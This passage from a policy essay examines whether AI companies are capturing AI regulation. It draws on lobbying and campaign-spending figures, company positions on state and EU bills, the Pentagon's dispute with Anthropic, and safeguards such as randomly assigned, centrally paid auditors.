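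These counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, which may differ from how much that channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the table of channels may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the industry's heaviest campaign spending, so donations would probably rank higher today. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their study as showing that they had.

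In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. Companies and governments most often justified these mechanisms by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers count contentious interpretations of copyright and privacy law as mechanisms, and they acknowledge that their method can't measure how much capture occurs.

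Public comments allow a more direct test of whether companies control the evidence that reaches regulators. If they did, their comments should contain more of it than other people's. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is good evidence that companies don't dominate the public record. However, a company that can meet officials privately has less need to comment publicly, and the study did not examine whether agencies took anyone's advice.

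### What the companies asked for

Stigler predicted that an industry powerful enough to use the state would seek control over entry. Events in the spring of 2023 seemed to support his prediction. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar appeal. "We have to prove that we can drive before we get a license," he said, in remarks quoted by the libertarian magazine Reason.

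In Europe, however, OpenAI had been trying to soften the AI Act. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold so that fewer models would face the strictest duties. Newcomers also lobbied, including Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who pressed for a provision that would have exempted Mistral, the start-up he had co-founded.

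The companies' positions on state bills show that a company can support a rule in principle but oppose its binding parts. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Washington. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and limit the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

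Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, the 2025 law that requires developers to publish safety plans but gives no one the power to stop a model. OpenAI did not endorse the law and asked California to accept compliance with the European code of practice, or an agreement with a federal testing office, as a substitute. Both companies spoke favourably of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the governor had agreed to amendments removing its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

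The main exception to this pattern is Amodei's 2026 plan for a regulator with the power to block releases. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, makes it unclear how hard the company would push for such a regulator.

Overall, this record fits Stigler's prediction less well than Peltzman's view that industries often resist new regulation. Stigler's prediction fits better on trade. Anthropic publicly favours strict limits on sales of advanced chips to China, and its lobbying disclosures covered export controls in the second quarter of both 2025 and 2026, according to Axios (2025) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The national-security case for these limits may well be sound, but Anthropic gains from them either way because they also hold back competing Chinese developers.

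### Lobbying and campaign money

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Specialist AI companies' spending on federal lobbying started from a low base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic's spending then rose to nearly $2 million in the second quarter. Meta still spends far more, with $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying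 as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier.

These sums are tiny for the companies involved. Anthropic's lobbying in the first half of 2026 cost about 0.02% of its revenue. If a protected position were worth even 1% of revenue, the company would have spent only about 2% of that position's value. By comparison, firms in the worked market have to waste 28% of their rents before a cap of three stops being worthwhile. But the disclosed figures leave out campaign money, research grants and advertising, and there is no licence to compete for yet.

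Campaign donations have been much larger. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on such giving, reports in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

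Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it didn't use the money on elections.

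The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result shows little about what voters wanted. In November, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

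The spending may still influence people who have already won office. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor the next AI bill, and that decision would not show up in election results. The larger of the two networks had donors who want fewer rules, which is the opposite of an industry united behind a barrier to entry. Brendan Steinhauser, of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, went further and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which overlooks Public First.

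### What critics and defenders make of it

The R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, makes a careful case for suspecting capture in AI rule-making, even if nobody is lying. It compares safety advocates to Baptists and established developers to bootleggers, who can use the advocates' respectable reasons to support rules that protect their own businesses. The developers have a strong motive because competition is hurting them. R Street reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind. Rules that cost every company the same amount would weaken the smaller ones, and officials who don't understand the technology would have to ask the leading companies how to write them.

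The Brookings commentary also draws on its author's experience as head of the FCC. American broadcasters' licences obliged them to promote competition, fairness and a variety of voices. Over time, the industry persuaded the government to weaken or remove many of those obligations, while the broadcasters kept their exclusive rights. An AI licence could likewise lose its safety conditions but remain a barrier to entry. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) also considers AI safety a field with enormous potential for capture.

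Many of these critics have interests of their own, though that doesn't make them wrong any more than Altman's interest makes him wrong. R Street wants private governance in place of public regulation. Brookings discloses donations from Google, Meta and Microsoft, although those companies have disagreed about licensing. A start-up founder co-wrote an Econlib essay that calls Altman's proposal a bid to restrict entry. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm holds stakes in companies that a licence might burden, and Meta and Hugging Face have built businesses around open models that a licensing agency might forbid.

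Defenders of regulation reply that the main bills exempt small developers, and that a company seeking barriers to entry would hardly want thresholds that exempt most of its potential challengers. They can also point out that much of the industry is spending money to prevent regulation. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers to entry in recent decades.

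The public record is not enough to establish what the companies' leaders intend. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little by supporting a law that requires them, and such a law may force careless rivals to spend money. A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues this explanation for some of the industry's support. Endorsing a transparency law is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or self-interest. Support for a rule that would burden the company more than its rivals would be much better evidence of sincerity. One example would be lobbying for a government power to stop the company's own next model, without asking for exceptions.

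### Officials with power over a developer

Besides capture, public-choice theory includes the tollbooth view, in which officials start the exchange. Campaign Legal Center accuses President Trump of turning fundraising for his 2025 inauguration into an invitation to bribery by abandoning the customary limits on donations. AI companies were among the interests that gave millions, and friendly policies followed. That sequence fits McChesney's theory, in which firms pay partly to avoid being harmed, but the administration may have favoured light regulation even without the donations.

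The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much leverage officials can have without any licensing law. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from defence contracts.

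Courts disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

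The designation differs from a licence because Anthropic could keep training models and selling them to everyone else. The Pentagon may also have had a real concern about depending on a supplier that could alter its product. But the dispute began over contract terms, and the government responded by using a security power. An agency that could block a model's release would have far more leverage in the next such dispute, and most companies would find it safer to give in than to sue.

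Other industries could put pressure on the agency too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies among the groups whose incomes AI threatens. A regulator with broad powers would hear from all of them and might protect their markets in the name of safety.

### Safeguards in the rules

Published criteria are the most obvious protection against favouritism. If the law lists the tests a model must pass, a developer whose model passes them can demand permission, and outsiders can see whether the agency treats companies alike. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which shut out new trunk airlines, had no such list and asked only whether each applicant would serve the public convenience and necessity. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and each developer agree on a list of specific requirements during training,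 and on an experiment to test each one. This is clearer than a general standard of safety, but a privately negotiated list could easily become more lenient for a familiar company. Publishing the requirements afterwards would help rivals and critics spot such leniency.

Compute thresholds also need regular review, since they go out of date quickly. But a mandatory review gives companies a chance to lobby, as they did over the European threshold. The best protection is to require the agency to consider both raising and lowering the threshold, and to publish its evidence. *Certified Safe* recommends research into better filters than compute, which is now a poor guide to capability.

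Expiry dates are meant to stop a rule from outliving its purpose. If Congress must vote to renew a licensing law after five years, the law's supporters have to show that it works. Many American states have periodically reviewed their licensing boards, but Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, writing in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review* in 2015, could find only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Renewal can also give the industry more influence. Congress renews the FDA's power to charge drug companies every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with those companies.

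### Safeguards in the agency

Where the fees go affects whom the agency depends on. An AI version of FINRA would be wary of upsetting the few developers that funded it. If the fees go to the treasury and Congress sets the budget, upsetting a developer doesn't directly reduce the agency's funding. The SEC works roughly this way, collecting fees on share trades while Congress decides what it can spend. There is little direct evidence that this arrangement reduces capture, and it leaves the agency exposed to pressure from legislators whom the same companies lobby. Multi-year funding would reduce that exposure.

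The agency also needs people who understand the models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. Some companies even help pay for technical staff in government. Such staff may be honest and useful, but the former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. A government can pay for its own frontier testers, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, but the institute has no power to demand a model and so still relies on companies to cooperate. Hadfield (2026) would start with a register of frontier models, so that the government at least knows which models exist before it tries to write detailed rules.

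Limits on moving between agency and industry address the incentive officials have to please a developer they hope to work for. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality. But officials may also try to impress future employers by being tough. A 2015 study of SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues mostly found this second effect. Lawyers who left for private practice had won tougher outcomes, though there were signs of leniency among some who joined firms that defend clients against the SEC. A waiting period before officials can join a company they regulated therefore seems more sensible than a general ban.

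### Safeguards outside the agency

A public-interest advocate is an official who argues for people without a lobbyist. Texas's Office of Public Insurance Counsel, for example, represents policyholders before the state's insurance regulator. Daniel Schwarcz studied such programmes for Carpenter and Moss's collection and judged that they could counter industry influence if the advocates were independent and had enough expertise. An AI advocate would need two separate mandates, because people at risk from a dangerous model and start-ups that cannot afford the licence want different things. Tran and colleagues found that universities and civil society groups already supply plenty of evidence, which suggests that these groups lack access to the private meetings rather than evidence.

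Judicial review forces agencies to explain their decisions and lets developers challenge them, but it is a limited defence against capture. Companies can afford to sue over a rule that is too strict, while members of the public often can't sue over one that is too weak. The threat of a lawsuit can also lead agencies to change their explanations more than the rules themselves. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Court rulings can also come too late. In Anthropic's case, the two rulings came months into the dispute, and in a market where models lose ground every week, a developer could lose its customers before it wins in court.

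The last safeguard takes much of the work away from the agency. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that private regulators compete to oversee developers under government supervision. The aim is to keep public control over the values involved without asking officials to write every technical rule. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the outcome. The Cato Institute (2026) suggests accredited evaluators and a self-regulatory body, with a federal agency making the final decision when a model's release is at stake. R Street would rely on the market, since an evaluator that approved bad models would lose its reputation and customers.

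That argument assumes that customers want strict evaluators, but the customers are developers, and a developer in a hurry wants a quick pass. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported an experiment on this problem with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

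The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence for any of the safeguards, because it was randomised and showed a change in the harm itself. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund would be a cheap improvement. It would not solve everything, because nobody can check whether a model is dangerous as reliably as a second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney.

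### Safeguards that work against each other

A government can't adopt all of these measures at full strength. In a 2024 essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues warn that proposals to license, register or audit AI often promise goals that no single rule can meet together. Protections against capture have the same problem.

Published criteria limit favouritism, but precise rules quickly go out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and making the rules more specific as knowledge improves. It assumes that frontier developers can cope with the uncertainty in the meantime. That is reasonable for Anthropic or Google but less so for a newcomer, which has fewer lawyers and no history with the agency. Broad principles also give officials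 the discretion that made the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic worrying. One compromise is to set out in law the grounds for refusing a licence, the deadline for a decision and the right of appeal, while leaving the safety measures flexible.

An agency also has to balance openness against secrecy. Outsiders can judge its fairness only if they can see its tests and reasons, but a published test is easier to train for, and some results could help people build weapons. *Certified Safe* calls for strict information security at the regulator so that companies will trust it with their secrets. An inspector general or a court with security clearance could review the secret part, though either would be easier to fool than public critics.

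Long waiting periods protect the agency from divided loyalties but make it harder to hire the experts it needs to avoid relying on companies. People who understand frontier models are scarce, and few would accept a government salary if the job then kept them out of the industry for years. Higher pay would ease this conflict, which is another reason to give the agency secure funding.

Court challenges and public hearings slow decisions, which is dangerous in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders avoid this delay by taking effect before the hearing, which is sensible when a model could spread within hours. Ordinary approvals are not this urgent, so regulators should give their reasons before acting.

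Using private auditors can leave government short of expertise. If the best evaluators all work for outside firms, the agency may have nobody who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and it will then depend on the auditors as heavily as it once depended on the developers.
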